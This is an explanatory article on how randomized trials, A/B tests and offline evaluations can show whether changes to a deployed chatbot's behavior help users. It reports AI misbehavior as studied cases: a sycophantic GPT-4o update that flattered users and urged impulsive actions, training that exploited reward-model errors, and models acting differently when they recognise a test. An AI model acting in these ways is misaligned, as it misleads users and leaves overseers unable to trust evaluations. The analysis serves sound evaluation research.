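# Randomized Trials as Evidence for Changes to a Deployed AI Model's Behavior

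## What it takes to show that a behavior change helps users

In a randomized trial, researchers assign consenting participants to two or more groups by chance, treat the groups differently, and compare them on measures chosen in advance. Medical researchers have long used such trials to decide whether a treatment works. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used them to test whether changing how an AI chatbot responds leaves its users better or worse off.

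Developers often change how a deployed chatbot behaves. They retrain its model, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) or alter settings such as memory, and this shifts the chatbot's tone, warmth or handling of a user in crisis. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year. The term behavior change covers any such alteration, whatever the technical method.

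Companies often describe behavior changes as better or safer for users. Most of their evidence comes from offline evaluations and A/B tests, which are cheaper than randomized trials. In an offline evaluation, the developer scores the model's answers to fixed prompts or simulated users. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns live users to one of two versions of a product and compares their ratings and usage logs. A randomized trial also measures user outcomes outside the chat, such as symptoms, loneliness, relationships and decisions.

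### Three claims about a less agreeable chatbot

Suppose a developer makes its chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the situation warrants. The developer might then claim that the chatbot agrees less, that users like it, or that users are better off. These claims concern different points on a causal chain, though an announcement can make them sound like one claim. The changed model gives different answers, which provoke different reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a feeling of being understood or a return visit the next day. Reactions repeated over weeks may then change something in a person's life. An effect can fade or reverse at any of these steps.

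An offline evaluation measures how a change to the model affects its answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, as judged by an automated grader that read the answers. That is good evidence that the newer model agrees less, but Anthropic said explicitly that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

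Companies use A/B tests to find out whether users like a change. OpenAI's small-scale tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These looked favorable for the GPT-4o update that the company rolled back as too sycophantic in April 2025. At Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, built an offline score to predict the results of A/B tests on a deployed assistant. The score was meant to predict engagement over seven days, which is still a measure of how users react.

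Only a study that follows people outside the chat can show that users are better off, and the results may contradict users' ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of one model. When 500 people tried all three, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic version. In a separate three-week study, people who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt no better understood by the people around them. Judged by satisfaction with social interactions, a developer who chose the version users preferred would have shipped the wrong one.

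Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) write in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that system behavior, patterns of use and user outcomes can inform one another but are "not interchangeable."

Effects also tend to shrink along the chain. Researchers compare them using the standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the measure. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic bots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by d = 2.32. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single conversation with the sycophantic version raised ratings of how much validation the chatbot gave by d = 0.73, and three weeks of conversations lowered social satisfaction by d = 0.20. The three numbers are not strictly comparable because the bots and participants differed between studies. Still,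 one would expect a decline, since many things besides a chatbot affect how satisfied people are with their friends.

### What random assignment adds

A company cannot tell whether chatbot use makes people lonely by comparing heavy and light users in its logs, because people choose how much they use a chatbot, and lonely people may use it more because they are lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give as a reason for running an experiment that observational studies cannot separate the effect of AI from differences that existed beforehand. In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, which Li, Jiang and Liu discuss, the chatbot versions that the researchers assigned at random had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers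 did not randomize the amount of use, so heavier use could have caused the worse outcomes or resulted from them.

If a coin flip decides who gets the less agreeable version, the two groups will be similar on average in age, loneliness, motives and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference comes from either the change or chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants may undermine the comparison by also using another model, and developers may do so by updating the model mid-study. The second problem is hard to avoid with a product that changes every few months.

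A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that reflects uncertainty due to chance. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true effect. (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers often overstate how certain this makes any single interval.) In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Over four weeks, participants rated the warm versions 7.40 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45, so a true difference near zero fits the data poorly. On helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. This suggests that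 any effect of warmth on perceived helpfulness is probably smaller than two or three points in either direction, but it doesn't show that there is no effect.

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which is the chance they accept of finding an effect when none exists. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace this pairing to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. That weighting looks doubtful for a safety claim, where a missed harm means the company releases a harmful change. A small study that reports "no significant harm" may also have had little chance of detecting any.

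Preregistration is a public record, made before data collection, of the outcomes researchers will measure and the analysis they will run. It stops them from measuring thirty outcomes and reporting only the three that came out well. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a reporting guideline for randomized trials, authors should report the registry, the date of registration and where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. In the three-week sycophancy study, for example, Ibrahim and colleagues had registered four primary outcomes. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one changed people's inclination to seek advice from AI rather than from friends and family, but made no statistically significant difference to the other three. They had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the drop in it deserves less weight than a change in a primary outcome would.

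### How an A/B test differs from a trial

Like a randomized trial, an A/B test assigns people by chance, and it usually includes far more of them. It is no weaker than a trial for causal inference. The two differ in what the company measures and for how long, who has agreed to the test, and what the company committed to beforehand.

The outcomes are whatever the product records, mainly ratings and usage. These are surrogates, quick measures used in place of the outcome that matters, and each needs its own validation. The tests are also short. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said the typical experiment lasts between three days and three months; an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most last two weeks or less. Platforms cannot wait even for their own long-term business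 results, and a change in someone's friendships may take longer still to appear.

Trials and A/B tests also differ in consent. Trial participants agree to a particular study before it starts, whereas *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a study of a deployed well-being assistant, describes A/B tests as running continuously and as "part of ordinary product operation." However, an A/B test draws on the product's ordinary users, whom a trial's paid volunteers may not resemble. Companies also commit to less when they run A/B tests. A company may well write down its metrics beforehand, but it seldom has to publish the plan or the result, and the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues convened described experimental estimates as one of several inputs to a launch decision.

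Companies could change this by running randomized trials on their own products, surveying consenting users for three months under a registered plan.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Take two groups of n people each and measure everything in standard deviations. Luck alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, testing for effects in both directions, the true effect must equal 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. The 1.960 is the threshold for significance, and the extra 0.842 ensures that the result clears the threshold four times out of five. Setting d = 2.802 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

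**n per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

The *Statistical primer* gives the formula and its constants for clinical studies. Technology companies use the same formula, and *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the rounded version, 16 divided by the squared effect, as a common rule of thumb. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the required sample.

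The table pairs these sample sizes with a thought experiment in which a billion users have loneliness scores that follow a bell curve, and 10% of them score above a cutoff for serious loneliness. A behavior change then raises everyone's score by d.

| Effect (d) | People needed per group | Additional users past the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 63 million |
| 0.2 | 393 | 40 million |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 19 million |
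| 0.05 | 6,300 | 9 million |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 3.5 million |

No individual would notice a shift of 0.02 standard deviations. On many questionnaires, patients notice a change of around half a standard deviation, which Naqvi and colleagues suggest as a starting point for deciding what matters. If everyone moves by the same small amount, the right-hand column exaggerates the effect, since a person just above the cutoff is hardly lonelier than a person just below it. But the average alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which 2% of users worsen by a full standard deviation and the rest do not change. Among a billion users, that would be 20 million people with a serious problem.

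Current trials are too small to detect effects of this size. The three-week sycophancy study had 1,364 participants, or about 340 per group if split evenly among its four groups, which by the formula is enough to detect roughly d = 0.21. Researchers can increase the effective sample size by measuring people repeatedly and adjusting for their baseline scores, but not a hundredfold. Stricter significance thresholds require even larger samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, which raises the formula's constant from 15.7 to about 26.6, although it allows a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Companies have enough users to detect an effect of 0.02, but they mostly do not measure the outcomes that academic researchers study with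 too few users.

### Access trials and behavior trials

A trial of a chatbot can fail to test a change in its behavior. An access trial compares people who have a chatbot with people who do not, while a behavior trial compares groups that all use a chatbot and differ only in how it behaves. *Principles and Guidelines* defines its subject as the effect of "AI access or use," which is what an access trial measures.

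Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of access by having 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This result is useful for deciding how much to use an assistant, but it does not show whether a developer should make the assistant less agreeable, because giving up a chatbot removes its agreeableness along with its speed, its knowledge and the hours spent typing to it. Ibrahim and colleagues isolated the behavior by comparing versions that shared one underlying model and identical instructions on tone and formatting, but differed in how they responded to the user's views. They also included a fourth group with no assigned AI, so the same study could compare having an assigned AI with having none.

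Behavior trials are harder to run than access trials because two versions of a chatbot share most of their features, so their effects are likely to be similar. Naqvi and colleagues report that in teaching health professionals, programs compared with no program typically show effects of 0.7 to 1.0, while two active programs often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, detecting an effect of 0.8 takes about 25 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 393. The ratios may be different for chatbots, but a developer who plans a behavior trial around the effects reported in access trials will probably recruit far too few people.

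A trial that compares only two versions of a model can miss harm that both cause. The less agreeable version could have better outcomes than the sycophantic one while both leave people worse off than having no chatbot. Detecting this would require a control group without a chatbot.

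## Offline evaluations: testing the model's answers

Developers use offline evaluations to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user without putting a real person at risk, and they can rerun the test on every new version. Many evaluations send the model one prompt and score one reply. In newer ones, a second model plays the user for ten or twenty exchanges, because some failures appear only after the user has pushed back or mentioned something worrying.

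### Simulated users

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians wrote its ten user profiles, which differ in age, symptoms, degree of risk and willingness to talk about it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the test against human judgment. Three models played each profile in conversations with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

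Clinicians rated the simulated users as mostly realistic in the problems they presented (a median of 4 on a five-point scale) but less so in how they wrote (a median of 3). The models simulating these users had instructions on how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. This weakens the test for guarded users, where it matters most because their risk is the hardest to recognize.

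A simulated conversation can also have a control condition. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as a friend or partner. The simulated user starts with an ordinary request, such as a homework question. Depending on the condition, the user then treats the chatbot more and more like a person, grows attached to it, hands over decisions to it, or does all three. In the control condition, the same character does none of this. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, with five repeats for each combination of eight models, four characters and five conditions. They needed the control to distinguish a chatbot that is warm to everyone from one that gives in to pressure from the user.

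*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on simulated users aged 13 to 17, using 106 scenarios developed with 12 clinicians. When the chatbot suggests outside help, for example, the software copies the conversation, and the simulated teenager accepts the suggestion in one copy and declines it in the other. The two conversations are identical up to that point, which would be impossible with real people. The researchers ran 983 variants of the scenarios on 18 chatbot configurations, with and without a system prompt telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and how to keep teenagers safe. They scored 32,555 conversations.

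Adding that system prompt is a behavior change, and SAFE-Teen provides good evidence of how it affects the answers. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and it fell for every chatbot. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, the same as before. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) described a similar weakness in a separate benchmark of 300 role plays, where six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. If a developer announced only the overall improvement in SAFE-Teen, the announcement would be accurate but would omit the most dangerous failure.

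The chatbot also failed more often on mental health diagnosis when the teenager argued after it had declined to give a diagnosis or set some other limit. Failures rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

These rates depend heavily on how failures are counted. Mock and colleagues recorded a failure if the chatbot failed a criterion in any branch of a scenario, so 43.3% is not the chance that the chatbot fails in a given conversation with a teenager. When they compared branches separately, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

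### Judges and how far they agree

A rubric breaks "safe" down into questions that a judge can answer. VERA-MH has five: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user toward human help, holds a supportive conversation and respects its limits as an AI. The judge rates each as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant, and a single serious mistake is enough for the worst rating. SAFE-Teen has 22 criteria. In CoMPASS, judges score every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot presents itself as a substitute for other people.

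Nobody is going to read 32,555 conversations, so a model usually does the judging, and researchers compare it with clinicians on a sample. Raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is. In SAFE-Teen's check on 30 conversations, the model judge matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of 612 cases, but most of those were cases where everyone could see that a criterion did not apply. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by luck:

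**α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 612 cases, alpha was 0.63. If all disagreements count equally, this implies that judges who answered at random, but chose each category as often as the real judges did, would have agreed about 76% of the time. In the 58 cases where both the judge and the clinicians scored an actual response, alpha was 0.66. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.70.

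VERA-MH met that standard, with an alpha of 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between a model judge and the clinicians' consensus. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two ends of the scale. The four model judges that Bentley and colleagues tried also identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that ran the study, and had trained on the rubric together. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might still object to its criteria.

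Singh and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, judge all 800 CoMPASS conversations, and found that the judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98) but scored them very differently. Claude gave the best score, 0, to 52.4% of replies, and GPT-5.2 gave it to only 8.9%. The worst chatbot's score was 7.1 times the best chatbot's when Claude was the judge, and 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was. In 10 of the 24 planned tests of whether pressure made a chatbot worse, the judges disagreed on statistical significance, and in 7 of those 10 they also disagreed on the direction of the effect.

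Changing the judge may therefore change how much better one version appears without changing which version comes out ahead. The halved sycophancy rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7 measures the size of an improvement, so it may depend on the judge.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a headline figure, based on live traffic, of 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. It also reports clinicians' ratings and automated offline tests. The three sets of numbers have different baselines and denominators.

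| Area | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic (against August's GPT-5) | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) | Compliant responses, automated tests (August's GPT-5, then October's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50%, then 97% |

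The denominator for live traffic is the responses in conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged as sensitive. OpenAI did not say how many there were, and it warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in detection can change the figures. Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI gave starting rates only for these tests, so readers can work out how often the model still fails only from their results. In the test on severe symptoms, for example, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%.

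That starting rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On such a set, a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would look like an improvement. OpenAI also used the same written standards to train the model and to grade it. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they came from people outside the training process. Those ratings also favored the new model, though by less and against an older baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. With only two options, desirable and undesirable, chance alone produces at least 50% agreement, so alpha could not have been higher than about 0.54.

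Offline tests are also an easy way to look for side effects. The addendum reported results in a dozen other areas. Most improved, but the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges gradually. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. The company gave neither the starting rates nor the number of test conversations. A 50% increase could mean going from 20% safe to 30% safe, which removes an eighth of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters.

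Results also depend on which settings the developer tests. For its August 2026 releases of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the mental health evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for most usage.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes every test. If it fails at a true rate p and the n tests are independent, it will pass all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sheet would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

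**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still fail at a rate of 3/520, or about 0.58%. In ten million conversations of the same kind, that would be nearly 58,000 failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. If a developer claims to have halved a model's failure rate, the rate is either still p or now p/2. A clean sheet is somewhat more likely if the claim is true. Its probability at rate p divided by its probability at rate p/2 is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ, where n is the number of prompts. For p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77; a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. The table applies the formula to someone who initially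 thinks the two rates are equally likely.

| Failure rate if nothing improved | Chance of passing all 520 tests at that rate | Probability that nothing improved, after a clean sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% |

A benchmark of ordinary size is quite informative about common failures but almost uninformative about rare ones, and a larger benchmark helps only up to a point. Kaur calculates that even finding no failures on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that nothing improved if the original failure rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000.

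A failure is more informative than a pass in this range. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a single failure among the 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as no failures. Actively searching for failures is also useful. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one attempt draws no harmful output, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%.

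This arithmetic is optimistic because tests are seldom independent and judges miss some failures. SAFE-Teen's 983 variants come from 106 scenarios, and a chatbot that fails one variant of a scenario will probably fail others. With no failures, the bound would be 0.3% if the variants were independent and 2.8% if all variants of a scenario passed or failed together. If a judge detects 77% of failures, the bound for 520 tests with no recorded failures rises from 0.58% to 0.75%.

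The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts in one benchmark, and about 5 in 10,000 prompts in a public collection of real chats concerned self-harm, so the expected rate is roughly one such failure in 90,000 prompts. This estimate holds only if real users' messages are about as difficult as the benchmark's.

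Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal that it is less careful in deployment.

### When a safe-sounding answer may be the wrong one

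So far, a failure has meant an answer that breaks the rubric. That doesn't establish whether the answer hurts anyone, which matters especially when two reasonable rubrics conflict. For example, in prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until it lessens. A therapist who rushes to comfort them can interrupt this process, but chatbot developers train their models to comfort people.

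*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from synthetic exposure-therapy sessions. In one, a patient reliving a car crash describes being frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference answer only asks for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 told the patient they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also suggested contacting emergency services or a crisis line if they felt unable to keep themselves safe.

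Three model judges scored the answers from 0 to 1. In the 175 scenarios one step below the highest severity, all four models scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging distress, but their scores for therapeutic appropriateness ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. This is the study's most solid result. A test of warmth alone would miss a chatbot that sounds caring but departs from the therapy it is supposed to deliver.

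The more dramatic results are less reliable. Appropriateness scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models at the highest severity, but only six scenarios were that severe. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's score at that severity as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The judges' agreement on appropriateness was 0.27 on a scale that, like alpha, corrects for chance, and their average scores ranged from 0.52 for the strictest judge to 0.90 for the most lenient. They agreed no better than chance on whether an answer gave false reassurance, one of the faults the paper attributes to safety training.

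Suhas BN and colleagues also tested the models on 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the model helps someone challenge an unhelpful thought. All four models did well, with overall scores from 0.93 to 0.96. The researchers then added language such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises. Sonnet's score dropped to 0.84 and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to 0.74, while Qwen's and Gemini's barely changed. This pattern differs from the exposure-therapy results, in which Qwen and Gemini often interrupted the exercises and Sonnet did so least, although the researchers present the new results as a replication.

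Sonnet lost points mainly because it completed the exercise and then checked on the person's safety. The instructions had told the models not to bring up crisis resources unless there was imminent danger, so the judges treated the check as interference. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that fails to ask about safety when someone may be at risk gets the worst rating. One evaluation can therefore penalize a safety check that another requires. More careful scoring cannot settle which rubric is right, because that depends on what happens to people who receive each kind of answer.

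The title claims that safety training caused the behavior and that the behavior is harmful, but this design cannot test either claim. The researchers compared four different models, not the same model with and without the training, so they cannot show that the training was the cause. Clinicians have reasons for the protocol, so breaking it could plausibly worsen recovery, but the study had no patients in whom to measure this. Suhas BN and colleagues acknowledge that "synthetic benchmarks are not a substitute for clinical trials." Their results suggest a good hypothesis for a behavior trial in which patients practice exposure exercises with either a comforting chatbot or one that follows the protocol.

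### Do good answers lead to good decisions?

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested directly whether a model's score predicts how well people do with its help. They posted *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* as a preprint in 2025 and later published the study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what might be wrong and what to do next, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever sources they normally would.

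When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the loss occurred during people's conversations with the model. People left out symptoms that the model needed, and they did not always pick out the right suggestion when the model made it. Simulated users did not reproduce the problem. Models playing the participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

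This is strong evidence against using a test score to predict how well people will do, but weaker evidence about behavior changes. Participants were imagining an illness, so the study measured their decisions rather than their health. It was also closer to an access trial than a behavior trial. An evaluation could overstate how well people do with both versions of a chatbot and still rank the two correctly. Three models are too few to tell whether that usually happens.

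The gap may also have narrowed since. The study used models from 2024, and a newer one might prompt people for symptoms they forget to mention. Simulated users seem to be improving too. Four clinicians assessed the simulator that Mock and colleagues chose for SAFE-Teen, rating its teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But no teenagers checked the replies, and a simulated user can sound realistic without making the mistakes that real patients make. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to test real people and simulated users on the same scenarios with current models. They could then use the differences to calibrate the simulation.

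## A/B tests: comparing versions on live users

An A/B test needs no simulated users. Real people bring their own questions, forget to mention things and leave when they have had enough.

### How a test runs

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the more detailed descriptions of A/B tests on a chatbot. It describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions of the model between August 2024 and April 2025. For each one, it randomly assigned eligible users to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days.

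Companies usually assign versions by account, so a person gets the same version on every visit. Someone who never opens the chatbot during the test cannot react to the new version. If only one in ten assigned users opens it, the average difference across everyone assigned is a tenth of the difference among those who open it. Analysts therefore count people in both groups only from the moment they could first have encountered the new version.

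The metrics come from clicks and logs. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same message and picks one. Because this method randomizes answers rather than people, it cannot detect effects that build up over weeks of using one version. Usage metrics can detect those effects if the test lasts long enough.

Meta judged its versions on two usage metrics. Breadth is the share of periods in the test window in which a person used the chatbot, averaged over the whole group. Depth is the total amount of use per person, counting only people who used it at all. Meta reported each as a percentage lift:

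**lift = 100 × (average with the new version / average with the current version − 1)**

Meta reported an 8.8% lift in breadth for its fourteenth version. If breadth is measured in days and people use the current version two days a week, that lift would bring them to about 2.18 days a week.

Depth can mislead because a new version can change who counts as a user. Suppose 80 regulars send 20 messages each and 20 casual users send 5 each, for an average of 17 messages per user. A version that drives away all the casual users raises the average to 20, an 18% increase, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so analysts need to read the two together.

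Companies also set guardrail metrics, which a change need not improve but must not make much worse. Typical examples are crashes, slow responses and complaints. For a behavior change, a guardrail could be the share of conversations in which the user shows signs of distress. A small test can miss real harm, so finding no statistically significant worsening is not enough. A safer rule is to set the largest acceptable worsening in advance and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit.

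After an A/B test, the developer has to decide whether to launch the new version. In early 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

### What live users add

According to the sample-size formula, an A/B test with a million people per group can detect an effect as small as about 0.004 standard deviations. If half of users normally return the next day, that is a change of 0.2 percentage points in the share who return. The smallest effect that the three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could detect was about fifty times larger. An A/B test also covers languages, moods and uses that recruiters would not think to include, and people have less reason to behave like study participants.

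Live tests can also expose errors in offline scores. Meta trained reward models to predict which of two replies human annotators would find more engaging, and used them to train and compare versions. On prompts from real users, a reward model rated Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of such comparisons. But in the A/B test, breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

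These predictions also become less accurate over time. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in live chats from November only 50% of the time, no better than chance. A later model whose training included November's data was right 65% of the time. A developer relying on an old offline score could not have known which version people now preferred.

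### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to a model separately and then combines them into one update. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model was learning partly from what users had liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

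The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used before deployment tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests looked good too. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and its metrics, and it launched the model because users who had tried it seemed to like it.

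The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed OpenAI's internal tests of ChatGPT updates for The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that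 HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and according to the article this happened before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI had already identified the problem but had not measured it.

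The rollback did not solve the problem either. It restored GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in math, science and coding. If the control in the A/B tests was GG, the version then in use, the tests compared HH with a model that already flattered people.

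OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The company said it would improve its A/B tests but did not say how. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published neither the technical details of its fixes nor the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases.

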